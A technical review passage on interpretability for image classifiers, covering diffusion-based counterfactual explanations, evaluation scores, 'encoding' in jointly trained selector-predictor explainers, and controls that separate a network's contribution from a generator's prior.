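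"Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations" (LDCE) emphasises that the diffusion model's implicit classifier serves only as a filter, so everything added to the image for the target class still comes from the explained classifier. That is true of each piece of the gradient that passes the filter, but choosing the pieces also adds information. LDCE keeps the explained classifier's gradient only at locations where it is within 50° of the implicit classifier's. Stable Diffusion's codes have four numbers at each location, so an unrelated gradient would pass by chance at about 12% of locations. LDCE then rescales what remains to a fixed overall length, so dropping the other 88% doesn't weaken the guidance. The pieces that pass have, on average, 79% of their length along the implicit classifier's direction. A classifier that had learned nothing about roosters might therefore still make the picture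 more like a rooster.

The filter is most likely to hide a shortcut that only the explained network uses. Suppose a classifier learned "lawn mower" from photographs, many of which carry a shop's watermark, and now relies on that watermark. The diffusion model was trained on other photographs and didn't learn the association. Where the watermark would go, the classifier's gradient pushes towards it, but the implicit classifier's gradient points in an unrelated direction, so the filter removes most of the push. The resulting picture shows a mower with no watermark, which gives a user no reason to suspect that the classifier relies on one. The filter would remove less of a push towards grass, since the diffusion model also associates grass with mowers. The filter therefore lets through the shortcuts that both models share, which the diffusion model could have added by itself.

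On ImageNet, 98.4% of the labels flipped without the filter. With it, 83.1% flipped using a diffusion model trained on ImageNet labels and 84.4% using one trained on captions. Some of the lost flips were surely adversarial noise, and losing those does no harm. Others may have depended on something that the classifier uses and the diffusion model doesn't, and someone looking for faults would most want to see those. The flip rates don't show how many of the lost flips were of each kind. Planting a watermark in the training data would be a more direct test.

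LDCE has some good evidence beyond the images it generates. A ResNet-50 had mistaken a young bald eagle for a kite, and the counterfactual for "bald eagle" had a white head, which young eagles lack. Farid and colleagues found 50 real photographs of young bald eagles on the internet, and the network misclassified 88% of them. It also misclassified 74% of the painted wooden spoons, which it took for maracas, and 48% of the closed-toe sandals, which it took for running shoes. Retraining the last layer on half of the photographs reduced the errors on the other half. The photographs show that the weakness is real, but the counterfactual may have suggested it without reflecting this network in particular, because a diffusion model asked for a bald eagle would add a white head for any classifier.

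### Class information from predictions and names

TIME, which Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie introduced in *Text-to-Image Models for Counterfactual Explanations*, needs no gradients from the classifier. It was designed for classifiers that users can query but not inspect. It teaches Stable Diffusion new words by adjusting the numbers that represent each word until prompts containing it reproduce a given set of photographs. Some of these words stand for the whole dataset and others for individual classes, which TIME learns from the photographs that the classifier assigned to each class. To make a counterfactual, it runs Stable Diffusion backwards from a photograph to a partly noisy version, using the words for the current class, and then removes the noise using the words for the target class.

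On CelebA-HQ, this method flipped 97.1% of the labels for smiling and 89.9% for age, with up to four settings tried per image. It took 45 seconds per image, compared with 163 seconds for DiME.

The classifier affects the new words only through its sorting of the photographs. If it agrees with the human labels on 95 photographs out of 100, the words will be almost the same as if a person had done the sorting. Two accurate classifiers that rely on entirely different features would therefore lead to nearly identical words. The words also include whatever the photographs in a group have in common, so grass would become part of "lawn mower" even if the classifier ignored it. An accurate classifier will recognise a convincing smile wherever it came from, so the high flip rate is consistent with this. Learning the words again from human labels and comparing the results would show how much the classifier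 contributes. The differences would probably be largest where the classifier makes many mistakes.

TIME did worse on BDD100k, a collection of driving scenes, where the classifier predicts whether a car should stop or go. It flipped 81.8% of the labels but altered most of each scene. In one example, it removed the red lights and added motion blur. Jeanneret and colleagues think such pictures can still help someone debug a classifier, though a viewer would struggle to tell which changes mattered.

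DiG-IN, which searches the inputs of Stable Diffusion, names the new class in the caption before it uses the classifier. To turn a dog into a cat, it first finds inputs that reproduce the photograph from a caption such as "an image of a dog at the beach". It then replaces "dog" with "cat" and runs the classifier-guided search. This departs from the standard that two of the same researchers had set with DVCE. Augustin and colleagues explain that the search needs a good starting point, and that swapping the word often doesn't make the classifier confident in the new class and changes more of the image than necessary. In a user study, 59.5% of the ratings favoured these counterfactuals over DVCE's, and 18.1% favoured DVCE's. But those ratings judge the pictures, and Stable Diffusion produces good pictures. Comparing the picture after the word swap with the finished one would give better evidence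 about the classifier, because the classifier had no part in making the first picture.

Sobieski and Biecek, in *Global Counterfactual Directions* (2024), search the latent space of a diffusion autoencoder for directions that flip a classifier's decision across many images. The autoencoder is separate from the classifier and uses a diffusion model as its decoder. They claim that its latent space "encodes the inference process of a given classifier".

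Taken literally, this can't be right if the autoencoder learned without the classifier, since swapping in another classifier would leave every code exactly as it was. The classifier only comes in when the researchers search for a direction. Moving a code $z$ a small distance along a direction $v$ changes the classifier's score by roughly

$$\nabla f(G(z))^{\top}J\,v$$

where $G$ is the decoder and $J$ is the matrix of its derivatives. If one direction works on a whole dataset, the classifier's output varies consistently with something that the autoencoder had already separated out, such as smiling. That is output agreement on a large scale, and better evidence than one counterfactual. It doesn't reveal how the network gets from pixels to a label. If the decoder always moves mouths and cheeks together, a classifier that uses only the mouth and one that uses only the cheeks can share the same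 direction.

### Pictures on which two classifiers disagree

DiG-IN can also search for an image that one classifier recognises and another doesn't. With $p_f$ and $p_g$ for the probabilities that the two classifiers give to label $y$, it maximises

$$p_f(y\mid x)-p_g(y\mid x)$$

This removes much of the ambiguity. If both classifiers confidently recognise a lawn mower, its image scores close to zero, however well Stable Diffusion draws it, so the search has to find something they treat differently. But this doesn't remove the prior. In the earlier two-feature example, with linear scores and weights $w_f$ and $w_g$, the same kind of search ends at $\Sigma(w_f-w_g)$, so the picture still gains grass even if the classifiers differ only in how strongly they respond to mowers.

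Augustin and colleagues compared an ordinary ImageNet classifier with CLIP, which assigns labels by matching images to text. For each class name, they started from an image generated by Stable Diffusion and searched for images that CLIP assigned to that class but the ordinary classifier did not. CLIP labelled plain waffles "waffle iron", stone bridges "steel arch bridge", and a spoon lying on a wooden table "wooden spoon". It also classified a picture of the words "space bar" in front of a starry background as the keyboard key.

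They then retrieved similar real photographs from LAION-5B, a large collection of captioned images, and found the same mistakes. In ImageNet's validation set, CLIP labelled 14% of the viaducts "steel arch bridge". As with the eagles, ordinary photographs confirmed an error first seen with generated pictures. The evidence is stronger here because the pictures had to get different outputs from two classifiers, so a good drawing of the class wouldn't have been enough.

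Another of their experiments found the kind of shortcut that counterfactuals should reveal. They edited photographs of a fireboat and an alligator to maximise a feature that earlier work had linked to the class "great white shark". The surface of the water changed, and the classifier classified the images as "great white shark", although the boat and the alligator were still clearly visible and no part of a shark had appeared. Because the search targeted the feature instead of the class and penalised changes to the main object, Stable Diffusion had little opportunity to draw a shark, which would have made the result ambiguous.

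### Confining the change to a region

The methods so far limit the second model in rather soft ways:

| Method | Where class information comes from | What limits the change |
|---|---|---|
| DiME | The explained classifier's gradient | Moderate starting noise, penalty on visible differences |
| DVCE | Gradients of the explained classifier and a robust one | Starting halfway through the noise, penalty on pixel differences |
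| LDCE | The explained classifier's gradient, filtered by the diffusion model | Moderate starting noise, penalty on pixel differences |
| TIME | Words learned from the classifier's predictions | Moderate starting noise |
| DiG-IN | The class name, then the explained classifier's gradient | Penalty on changes to the background |

Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint*, argue for strictly confining changes to a region of the image. In their example, a recent method altered a photograph of a jay until the classifier labelled it a bulbul. The method changed the bird's head and feathers, but also the texture of the branch and even the copyright caption. Any of these might have changed the label. The researchers warn of confirmation bias, since a viewer who expects a bird classifier to rely on heads will notice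 the changed head and accept it as the explanation.

The RCSB method changes only the pixels inside a chosen region. It uses a model related to diffusion models and trained to fill in missing parts of images, and the classifier's gradient guides the filling. A user can draw the region by hand. Otherwise, the program divides the image into small squares and selects those that most influence the classifier's output according to Integrated Gradients, which scores each pixel's importance.

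These are some of the results on ImageNet. FID measures realism (lower is better), and S3 measures similarity to the original image (higher is better).

| Change | Method | FID | S3 | Labels flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra and sorrel horse | DVCE | 33.1 | 0.62 | 57.8% |
| | RCSB, 30% of the image | 13.0 | 0.82 | 99.7% |
| | RCSB, 10% of the image | 8.0 | 0.88 | 94.7% |
| Cheetah and cougar | DVCE | 46.9 | 0.70 | 99.0% |
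| | RCSB, 30% of the image | 30.2 | 0.87 | 100.0% |
| | RCSB, 10% of the image | 17.2 | 0.92 | 100.0% |

The flip rates are impressive, given that most of the photograph is unchanged. The other two scores need some caution, because copying 90% of the pixels from a real photograph is bound to help both, and both also improve as the region shrinks. Sobieski and colleagues list much higher FIDs for LDCE, such as 84.2 for the zebras and horses, but those figures seem to come from a smaller test. The corresponding flip rates are all whole percentages, as they would be with 100 images, and FID tends to be higher for small samples.

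Restricting changes to one region of the image can show whether the classifier needs the background, which the other methods leave open. Suppose a mower is added to part of a photo of a garage floor, and the classifier's output changes to "lawn mower". The background is still a garage floor, so the classifier evidently doesn't need grass. In the two-feature example, this amounts to changing the mower feature while keeping the grass feature fixed, which the prior had prevented.

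Limiting the edit to one region makes it easier to separate the classifier's contribution from the diffusion model's, but doesn't separate them completely. Sobieski and colleagues changed the jay's head in one picture and its body in another, and each change was enough to produce "bulbul". They say that one can then be certain what the new prediction rests on, but one can be certain only of the region. The new head may differ in colour, crest and beak all at once, and the model that filled it in learned how those features go together. A faint adversarial pattern inside the region could also contribute.

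The choice of region can also bring the confirmation bias back. A user who suspects that the classifier relies on the head will mask the head, get a bulbul and take the result as confirmation, although masking the body would have worked just as well. A user who masks only the animal can't discover that the classifier also responds to the branch. Trying every region, including the background, and reporting all the flip rates would guard against this. Automatic selection removes the influence of the user's expectations, but it makes the explanation depend on Integrated Gradients.

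### Scores that a prior can earn alone

Most papers on these methods report scores for realism, closeness to the original image and whether the label flipped. A diffusion model with a strong prior can do well on a surprising number of these scores without using the classifier being explained.

FID, the usual measure of realism, passes real and generated images through an Inception network and compares the means and covariances of the resulting features. It doesn't use the classifier being explained. Images that have hardly changed also score well. One version of ACE, another counterfactual method by the DiME researchers, finishes by restoring original pixels. On smiling faces, that step reduced FID from 26.1 to 3.21, while the flip rate went from 95.7% to 95.0%. A variant called sFID removes the advantage of staying close to the original by comparing the counterfactuals with photographs that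 the method didn't edit, but it still measures only realism.

Closeness scores include pixel distances, S3 (which compares features from a separate network), and face verification (which checks whether a face still belongs to the same person). An unchanged image gets a perfect score on all of them, and also on a count of changed attributes. Farid and colleagues found that S3 tended to fall as the flip rate rose, with a rank correlation of -0.83 across the results they compared. A prior scores better on Correlation Difference when it reproduces the correlations in its training data.

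The flip rate does involve the explained classifier, and DiME's unguided run reached only 8.6%. But the diffusion model in that run had no information about the target class. A diffusion model given a class name, or words learned from sorted photographs, can draw the target so convincingly that any accurate classifier will give the intended label. COUT is a stricter score. It copies pixels from the counterfactual into the original, starting with those that changed most, and tracks how quickly the classifier's scores shift towards the target. A well-drawn cat's face in the right place would also score well on COUT.

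A high flip rate is therefore stronger evidence about the classifier when the class information came only through the explained network, as in DiME. Even then, it shows only that the classifier's output matches the intended class. For methods that use class names or learned words, the difference in flip rate between the full method and the same method with the classifier switched off would be more informative.

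## Explainers that pass the answer to the classifier

A diffusion model given the name of the target class can draw that class without any help from the classifier. A second model trained to make a classifier succeed can also supply the answer itself, in a way that is harder to notice. It can recognise the object and then signal the label through the form of its explanation, even if nothing in the explanation is evidence for that label. Researchers call this *encoding*. The clearest cases involve selectors, second models that hide most of an input and show only the part that supposedly matters.

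### One pixel for cats, another for dogs

*Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) illustrates the problem with a selector that keeps one pixel of each photograph, from the left half for a cat and from the right half for a dog. Suppose the pixel is always grey background and the rest of the photograph is blacked out. A second network, the predictor, has to name the animal from this masked photograph alone. It soon learns that left means cat and right means dog, so if the selector recognises every animal, the predictor is 100% accurate.

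The grey pixel would look the same in a picture of either animal. All the information is in its position, which the selector chose after processing the whole photograph. Someone who trusted the selections would conclude that a patch of background separates cats from dogs, and the perfect score would seem to confirm it. Limiting the selector to fewer pixels doesn't prevent this, because even a single pixel in a 224 by 224 picture has 50,176 possible positions, more than enough to encode any of ImageNet's 1,000 labels.

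### Training a selector and a predictor together

Nobody has to design such a code, because ordinary training can produce one. L2X, which Chen, Song and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Learning to Explain*, trains a selector and a predictor together. The selector gives every feature of an input (a pixel or a word, for example) a score. Training draws up to $k$ features at random, favouring high scores, and sets the rest to zero. The predictor $g$ then tries to reproduce the explained network's output from what is left. With $P_m(y\mid x)$ for that output and $V_\theta(x)$ for the selector's mask, the objective is

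$$\max_{\theta,\alpha}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_y P_m(y\mid x)\,\log g_\alpha\big(y\mid V_\theta(x)\odot x\big)\Big]$$

The choice to show or hide a pixel has no useful gradient, so L2X adds random noise to the logarithms of the scores and passes the sums through a sharpened softmax. The resulting mask values are mostly close to 0 or 1 but still change smoothly with the scores, so the gradient can reach the selector. After training, the user sees the $k$ features with the highest scores.

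The explained network only supplies the targets and never receives a masked input. The selector and predictor learn together, so they can develop a code that no other network can interpret. Chen, Song and colleagues derived the objective as a lower bound on the mutual information between the selected features and the output. But *Explaining by Removing* (2020) points out that this interpretation holds only if the predictor gives the true probability of each label given the selected features. In the example, that probability is one half for a grey pixel, but the predictor gives 1.

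In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) proved that encoding can be the best solution to this kind of objective. If the input fully determines the label, there are at least as many features as labels, and the objective penalizes every extra feature selected, then the best jointly trained pair selects at most one feature per input.

### Scoring with random masks

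To detect encoding, Jethani and colleagues built EVAL-X, a separate evaluator trained on images in which each pixel has a 50% chance of being hidden, regardless of what the image shows. The pattern of hidden pixels therefore carries no information about the label, and the evaluator has to rely on the visible values. With enough training, it should give the true probability of each label for any set of visible pixels. They also used such a predictor to train a new selector, REAL-X.

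They compared REAL-X with three jointly trained methods on the MNIST digits. Two of these are INVASE, which decides separately for each pixel whether to show it, and BASE-X, a control that shares REAL-X's optimisation procedure. For each method, they chose the setting that showed the fewest pixels while keeping accuracy within 5% of the 97.8% reached by a network that saw the whole image.

| Method | Accuracy of its own predictor | Accuracy of the evaluator |
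|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

L2X reached 96.0% accuracy with a single pixel, while the evaluator reached 11.4%, about what always answering "1" would get. BASE-X encoded some 1s and 7s by showing only a few pixels or none.

The 11.4% should be treated with some caution. The evaluator was trained on images with about half of their 784 pixels visible, and practically none with just one, so its answers for single pixels are extrapolations. Jethani and colleagues checked the evaluator against separate models trained on each subset of features and found similar scores, but that check is feasible only when there are few features. Even so, L2X's selections were of little use to a network that hadn't learned the code.

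The same thing happened with chest X-rays, where the task was to tell enlarged hearts from normal ones. L2X's accuracy fell from 75.0% to 54.0% under the evaluator, and BASE-X's from 74.3% to 51.7%. About half the X-rays showed an enlarged heart and the test set had 300 images, so neither result is clearly better than guessing. Two radiologists ranked the four methods on 50 X-rays by whether the visible parts were enough for a diagnosis. REAL-X had the best average rank at 1.08, followed by BASE-X at 2.29, INVASE at 2.85 and L2X at 3.57. The radiologists judged evidence of the disease, though, and a classifier might use something else.

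The evaluator detects a missing *control-flow* feature, one that determines which other features matter, less well. In a synthetic dataset with eleven features, the eleventh determined which of the others produced the label. REAL-X always selected it, while L2X did so only 24.3% of the time, but the evaluator's accuracy was nearly the same on both sets of selections, at 68.6% for REAL-X and 68.4% for L2X. The area under the ROC curve separated them somewhat better, at 0.774 and 0.742.

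### A definition, and the scores that miss it

Puli and colleagues give a definition that covers both the grey pixel and the missing control-flow feature. Let $v$ be a set of positions, $x_v$ the values there, and $E_v$ an indicator that equals 1 when the explainer selects exactly those positions. An explanation is encoding if, for some set of explanations that occurs with positive probability,

$$y \not\perp E_v \;\mid\; x_v=a$$

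Someone who knows the visible values can still learn about the label from the explainer's choice to show them. For example, seeing a grey pixel on the left leaves the probability of a cat at one half, but knowing that the explainer chose this pixel raises it to 1.

They use a small example to compare tests for encoding. Three fair coin tosses give $a$, $b$ and $c$, each 0 or 1. If $c=1$, the label equals $a$ with probability 0.9, and if $c=0$, it equals $b$ with probability 0.9. An explainer that shows $a$ when $c=1$ and $b$ when $c=0$, but never $c$, is encoding. The label matches $a$ with probability 0.7 if we know only the value of $a$. If we also know that the explainer chose to show $a$, we can infer that $c=1$, and the probability rises to 0.9.

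ROAR and FRESH, two earlier tests, remove the selected features and check whether the remaining ones still predict the label. Here they don't, so both tests give the encoding explanation a perfect score. EVAL-X uses the average log-probability that the visible values alone give to the correct label. STRIPE-X, which Puli and colleagues propose, subtracts a penalty from it:

$$\text{STRIPE-X}=\text{EVAL-X}-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[I(E_v;y\mid x_v=a)\big]$$

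The penalty measures how much the selection reveals about the label beyond the visible values. The results below are for the example with $\alpha=20$, the value used in their experiments.

| What the explainer shows | Encoding? | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| $c$ and the toss it points to | No | -0.33 | -0.33 |
| The toss that $c$ points to, without $c$ | Yes | -0.44 | -2.48 |
| Always $a$ | No | -0.61 | -0.61 |
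| Always $c$ | No | -0.69 | -0.69 |

EVAL-X gives its best score to an explanation that doesn't encode. Puli and colleagues prove that this holds in general and call it weak detection. But in this example, EVAL-X ranks the encoding explanation above the two that always show the same toss. Strong detection requires every encoding explanation to score below every non-encoding one, which STRIPE-X achieves if $\alpha$ is large enough.

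The difference matters when an explainer can show only one part of the input, because that limit may rule out the best explanation. Puli and colleagues made images from four patches, two showing a colour and two showing an animal. The colour determined which animal picture set the label. REAL-X was designed to prevent encoding, but when it could show only one patch, it still encoded by showing the relevant animal and leaving out the colour on every image.

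STRIPE-X also has drawbacks. It ranks an explainer that always shows $c$, which alone gives no information about the label, above one that shows the relevant toss and omits $c$. It also relies on learned estimates of the penalty, and $\alpha$ magnifies their errors.

Encoding can occur without a predictor trained alongside the explainer. Puli and colleagues asked Llama 3, a language model, to judge short film reviews and select every word it had relied on. Some reviews ended by telling the reader to swap their two adjectives. On more than 70% of the reviews, the model selected the adjective that described the film but left out the sentence that determined which adjective applied.

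### Codes without blank pixels

Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026), in *Hide&Seek*, trace much of the problem to the fixed value, usually zero, that marks hidden features. Their method trains both networks together but replaces part of each feature with a random draw from that feature's values in the data:

$$z_i=m_i x_i+(1-m_i)\hat{x}_i$$

Here $m_i$ is between 0 and 1 and $\hat{x}_i$ is the random replacement. The input no longer contains blanks whose positions the predictor could use. Ellinson and colleagues found no leakage in their experiments, even with highly correlated features. They also note that REAL-X's predictor has to handle every possible subset of features, which is a weakness because the number of subsets grows exponentially with the number of features.

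They argue that leakage becomes impossible if the altered inputs have the same distribution as the originals. This is too strong if leakage includes every kind of encoding. Suppose a background pixel is light or dark at random, regardless of the animal in the picture. A selector keeps the pixel if it is light and the animal is a cat, or if it is dark and the animal is a dog. Otherwise, it lets the method replace the pixel at random. The pixel is still light half the time overall, but it is light in 75% of the cat pictures and dark in 75% of the dog pictures. A predictor can therefore name the animal correctly three times out of four from a pixel that originally had nothing to do with it. With several such pixels, it could do better. A penalty on the number of features kept may well prevent this in practice.

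A related problem affects classifiers that first predict human-readable concepts and then predict a label from them. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) describes how training often puts extra information about the input into the concept values, so the label no longer depends only on the concepts' intended meanings. Generators and autoencoders that redraw a whole picture also pass on information only through the values they produce.

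### Redrawing a picture for a frozen classifier

A frozen classifier can't learn a new code. If it doesn't already respond to a grey pixel on the left as a sign of a cat, training the second model won't change that. But the second model can learn which patterns the classifier does respond to. Suppose that for each label $k$ there is a faint pattern $\delta_k$ that makes the classifier answer $k$ when added to almost any photograph. A second model that makes its own guess $h(x)$ about the label could then produce

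$$x'=x+\delta_{h(x)}$$

The classifier would be about as accurate on these pictures as the second model's guesses. A mild version of this could explain why retraining an autoencoder made most of Palacio and colleagues' classifiers more accurate.

Unlike the position of the grey pixel, $\delta_k$ provides some information about the explained network, because it works only if that network responds to it. The adjusted input has output agreement, but the pattern may never occur in an ordinary photograph, so the network may not use it to recognise a cat.

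The definition by Puli and colleagues doesn't directly apply to redrawn pictures. It compares the label's probability given the visible values with its probability once one also knows that the explainer selected them, but a redrawn picture involves no selection. One could ask how often ordinary photographs that look exactly like the redrawn picture have the intended label, but that question has no answer if no camera would ever produce such a picture.

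Recent work on counterfactual images shows that a search can easily find patterns of this kind. Goldwasser and Hooker (2025), in *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*, search a generator's codes to avoid them, but that may not be enough. In *Looking in the mirror* (2025), REVISE made convincing changes to pictures of clothes, but its changes to handwritten digits looked more adversarial. This is a judgement by eye on seven selected examples. The user supplies the target label in these methods, so the second model has no answer to work out, and the results are not evidence that a trained second model uses such patterns to pass on its own guesses.

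*Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) builds its changes from explanations of the classifier itself, without a second model. According to the paper, a counterfactual may reflect the classifier's decision boundary, the generator's prior, or artefacts of the optimisation. Without a generator, the changes cannot reflect a generator's prior, but artefacts of the optimisation can remain, as they did in the direct pixel search on a handwritten nine.

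### Withholding labels and changing the scorer

One test is to train the second model on the explained network's own outputs instead of the true labels. If the gain in accuracy then disappears, it probably came from the labels. But the second model can still learn to predict the network's outputs and signal those instead of the true labels. L2X takes its targets from the explained network, and the proof by Jethani and colleagues also holds for labels from a model.

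A stricter test would leave some classes out of the second model's training. If the model has never had a label for a lawn mower, it has had little chance to learn a private signal for one. If accuracy improves as much for lawn mowers as for the classes in the training set, the improvement is probably general, such as removing noise. If accuracy for lawn mowers doesn't improve, a class-specific signal becomes more likely, although the second model might also have learned to sharpen real details that only the other classes have. Signals learned for similar classes could also carry over to lawn mowers, so leaving out whole groups of related objects would be better.

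Researchers could also train the second model on deliberately wrong labels, for example by labelling every cat "dog". If the classifier then answers "dog" to redrawn pictures in which people still see only a cat, the second model can pass on an answer even when the photograph contradicts it. This would not show that it passes on answers in ordinary training, where the photograph already supports the label.

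Another option is to show the adjusted inputs to an independently trained classifier. A signal that exploits quirks of one network should often fail on another. The second classifier must not be trained on the adjusted inputs, since it could then learn to read the signal, the flaw that Jethani and colleagues found in ROAR. The result depends on which second classifier is used, since VGG and Inception would lead to opposite conclusions about the images from ResNet's decoder. A low score may also mean that the explained network relies on something the second classifier doesn't.

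A high score is not conclusive either. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, tested this on film reviews. From each review, they selected the tokens (roughly, words) that were most typical of the classifier's verdict in the training data. The classifier influenced the selection only through its verdict. EVAL-X recovered the correct sentiment 83.7% of the time from ten tokens and 92.4% from 100, almost the same as the classifier's own 92.5%.

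They also tried to fool an evaluator they had no access to by training four evaluators of their own from different random starts and selecting tokens by majority vote. With 100 tokens, the target evaluator reached 91.0%. When they used only one evaluator of their own, the results averaged 83.4% and varied much more. So an explainer can get a high score from an independent evaluator by targeting what several similar models have in common.

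Hsia and colleagues count these explanations as encoding because they depend only on the predicted label. Many may not count as encoding under Puli and colleagues' definition, since words such as "terrible" do indicate a bad review. The two groups address different failures. Words or the details of a redrawn picture can be good evidence for the label even if the classifier ignored them.

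## Changing the network while keeping the second model fixed

Most of the tests so far examine a finished explanation. A researcher can also retrain the explained network on different photographs, keep the second model unchanged, and compare the pictures from before and after. Any consistent difference must come from the network. The extreme version of this change is to replace the network's learned weights with random ones. DiG-IN uses a similar idea when it searches for images on which two classifiers disagree.

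### Shuffled, recoloured and blurred classes

Nguyen and colleagues ran such a control in 2016 to find out whether their images show "what the neurons prefer or what the prior prefers". They trained three networks with CaffeNet's architecture, each on 1,000 classes of ordinary ImageNet photographs and 1,000 classes of altered ones. For one network they cut each altered photograph into quarters and rearranged the quarters at random, for another they swapped the colour channels, and for the last they blurred the photographs. They then used one generator, trained on ordinary photographs, to make pictures for all three networks.

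The alterations showed up in the pictures. Units for ordinary classes often gave coherent objects with natural colours and sharp textures, while units for altered classes gave cut-up objects, swapped colours or washed-out detail, depending on the network. If the generator imposed natural colours on everything, the pictures for the recoloured classes would have had natural colours too. This is good evidence that the pictures are faithful, in the sense of being consistent with what the network has learned. The comparison is fair because the ordinary and altered units belong to the same network. The search settings favoured good-looking pictures, which would if anything have made the alterations less visible.

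But the control tested very large differences. Each alteration affected whole photographs, and the network had to tell an ordinary brambling (a kind of finch) from an altered one, so it had to learn to respond to the alteration. The grass under a lawn mower is a harder case because the unit's response to grass may be weak and the generator may add grass by itself, whereas it had no tendency to shuffle the quarters of a picture. The control also doesn't show whether fine detail comes from the network or the generator. The generator could have supplied the pattern on a brambling's wing in every picture, because none of the three networks learned from bramblings with a different wing. The researchers compared panels of pictures by eye and did not count how often a given feature appeared.

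### Whole buses and patches of fur

Some of the 2016 pictures show a complete table lamp in the middle of the frame, while others show a patch of dog fur or a school bus half out of view. To find out why, Nguyen and colleagues took five classes whose pictures lacked a whole, typical view: school bus, cup, Irish terrier, tabby cat and hartebeest. They moved the photographs with such a view, which they call canonical, into five new classes. They then enlarged each class to about 1,300 images and trained a network on all 1,005 classes.

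The units for the new classes produced whole buses with wheels and windows, and terriers standing on four legs, while the units for the leftover photographs still produced fragments and textures. So the generator could draw a whole bus all along, and whether it did depended on what the network had learned. This test is closer to the lawn mower problem than the shuffled quarters are, because the generator might have added a whole bus on its own.

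Nguyen and colleagues also counted canonical photographs in the original classes. These made up 2% of the photographs of school buses, 3% for tabby cats, 4% for terriers, 6% for hartebeests and 18% for cups. In five classes that usually gave whole objects, the shares were 19% for joysticks, 29% for lipsticks, 31% for table lamps, 39% for beacons and 49% for bramblings. This broadly fits their explanation, but cups and joysticks gave different results even though their shares differ by only one percentage point. Something else must also matter, perhaps how easily the generator draws each object.

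In the same paper, the researchers saved a copy of CaffeNet every 10,000 training steps and generated pictures for each copy. Early on, the pictures for "swimming trunks" showed people against a blue ocean. At around 300,000 steps, they changed to showing the item of clothing. The generator and the architecture stayed the same while the network's weights changed. This is only one class, but it suggests that a background in a generated picture can reflect the network.

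Another comparison used a network trained on a tenth of ImageNet, which labelled only 20.2% of new photographs correctly, against 57.4% for the fully trained one. The pictures generated for it were worse but still recognisable. Nguyen and colleagues take this as a sign that the generator isn't too specialised to well-trained networks, but it could also mean that the generator can complete an object from poor guidance.

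### One network through different generators

The results are less reassuring when the network stays fixed and the generator changes. Nguyen and colleagues tried four generators on CaffeNet, each trained to rebuild photographs from the activations of a different CaffeNet layer. Generators for the third and fifth layers, which are convolutional, typically produced many repeated fragments. Generators for the sixth and seventh layers, where each unit receives input from the whole image, produced coherent objects. Someone who saw only the fragmented pictures might conclude that CaffeNet recognises objects by their pieces.

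The researchers blame the search. Each number in a code for an early layer affects only a small patch of the image, so the search has to coordinate many patches to form one robin instead of four. These codes also contain far more numbers, which makes them harder to optimise. Both explanations are plausible, and neither concerns what CaffeNet learned. The researchers still took the coherent pictures as evidence that CaffeNet had learned global structure, contrary to an earlier hypothesis that such networks often ignore it. The shuffled classes support part of this conclusion, since a CaffeNet-type network evidently can distinguish whole objects from rearranged ones. But how complete an object looks in a given picture depends heavily on the generator.

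Even the preferred generator, the one for the sixth layer, drew the faces of people and animals badly, including for some hidden units where an older method with hand-made rules had produced better ones. If its pictures for a unit show no clear face, that is therefore only weak evidence that the unit does not respond to faces.

Using the same generator also doesn't guarantee a fair comparison between architectures. The pictures were best for CaffeNet, whose activations the generator had learned to invert, worse for GoogLeNet, and worst for ResNet-50. Yet ResNet-50 is more accurate than GoogLeNet, with the right label among its top five predictions 93.3% of the time, compared with 88.9%. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that the pictures got worse because the other networks differ from CaffeNet, or because gradients travel less well through deeper networks. Either way, a viewer who compared CaffeNet's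 pictures with ResNet's could easily mistake a poor match between network and generator for a difference in what the networks respond to. The control with altered classes avoided this problem by using one architecture throughout.

### Crossing networks with generators

In a crossed design, the researcher makes pictures for every combination of several networks and several second models, then counts how often a feature appears in each. The numbers below are invented and give the share of lawn mower pictures that contain grass.

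| | Generator 1 | Generator 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Network A | 80% | 30% |
| Network B | 75% | 25% |

Switching from network A to network B lowers the share by 5 points with either generator, while switching from generator 1 to generator 2 lowers it by 50 points with either network. Someone who saw only the 80% could not know the size of either effect.

With 100 pictures per combination, the standard error of the network's effect is about 4.3 points, so an effect of 5 points could easily be chance. About 300 pictures per combination would bring the standard error down to 2.5 points.

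The two contributions don't always add up so neatly. Suppose instead that generator 1 can draw mowers only on lawns or lawn-like backgrounds, and that the results, again invented, are 80% for both networks with generator 1, but 60% for A and 10% for B with generator 2. Averaged over the generators, the network's effect is 25 points, which describes neither column. It is zero with generator 1 and 50 points with generator 2. Statisticians call this an interaction and measure it by subtracting one difference from the other:

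$$(A_1-B_1)-(A_2-B_2)=(80-80)-(60-10)=-50$$

A large interaction between network and generator may mean that one generator cannot show a real difference between the networks. Averaging over generators would then understate that difference, so it is better to report results for every combination of network and generator.

A more basic limitation is that the design measures how much the networks differ, so two networks that both depend strongly on grass would show no difference. Likewise, if every generator learned from photographs of mowers on lawns, grass would appear in all the pictures, and comparing the generators would not reveal that it came from their shared prior. A useful crossed design therefore needs at least one network known not to use grass, perhaps because its training photographs showed mowers equally often on every surface, and at least one generator with a different prior.

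*Gradient-free activation maximization for identifying effective stimuli* (Xiao and Kreiman, 2019) came close to a crossed design. Its method, XDream, was built for neurons in the brain, whose gradients can't be computed. XDream shows a unit 20 generated images at a time, uses a genetic algorithm to combine and vary the codes of the images that activate it most, and repeats this for 500 rounds. Xiao and Kreiman tested it on artificial networks with eight generators, one for each layer of CaffeNet, and with raw pixels. The targets were units in several layers of CaffeNet and in the output layer of Inception-ResNet-v2, a very different network.

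With both networks, generators for the fourth layer and above mostly reached similar activations, which were higher than those from generators for earlier layers. Raw pixels did poorly except for units in CaffeNet's second layer, where nearly everything worked equally well. In a separate test of one generator on seven networks, its images activated the vast majority of units more than any of 1.4 million ImageNet photographs did.

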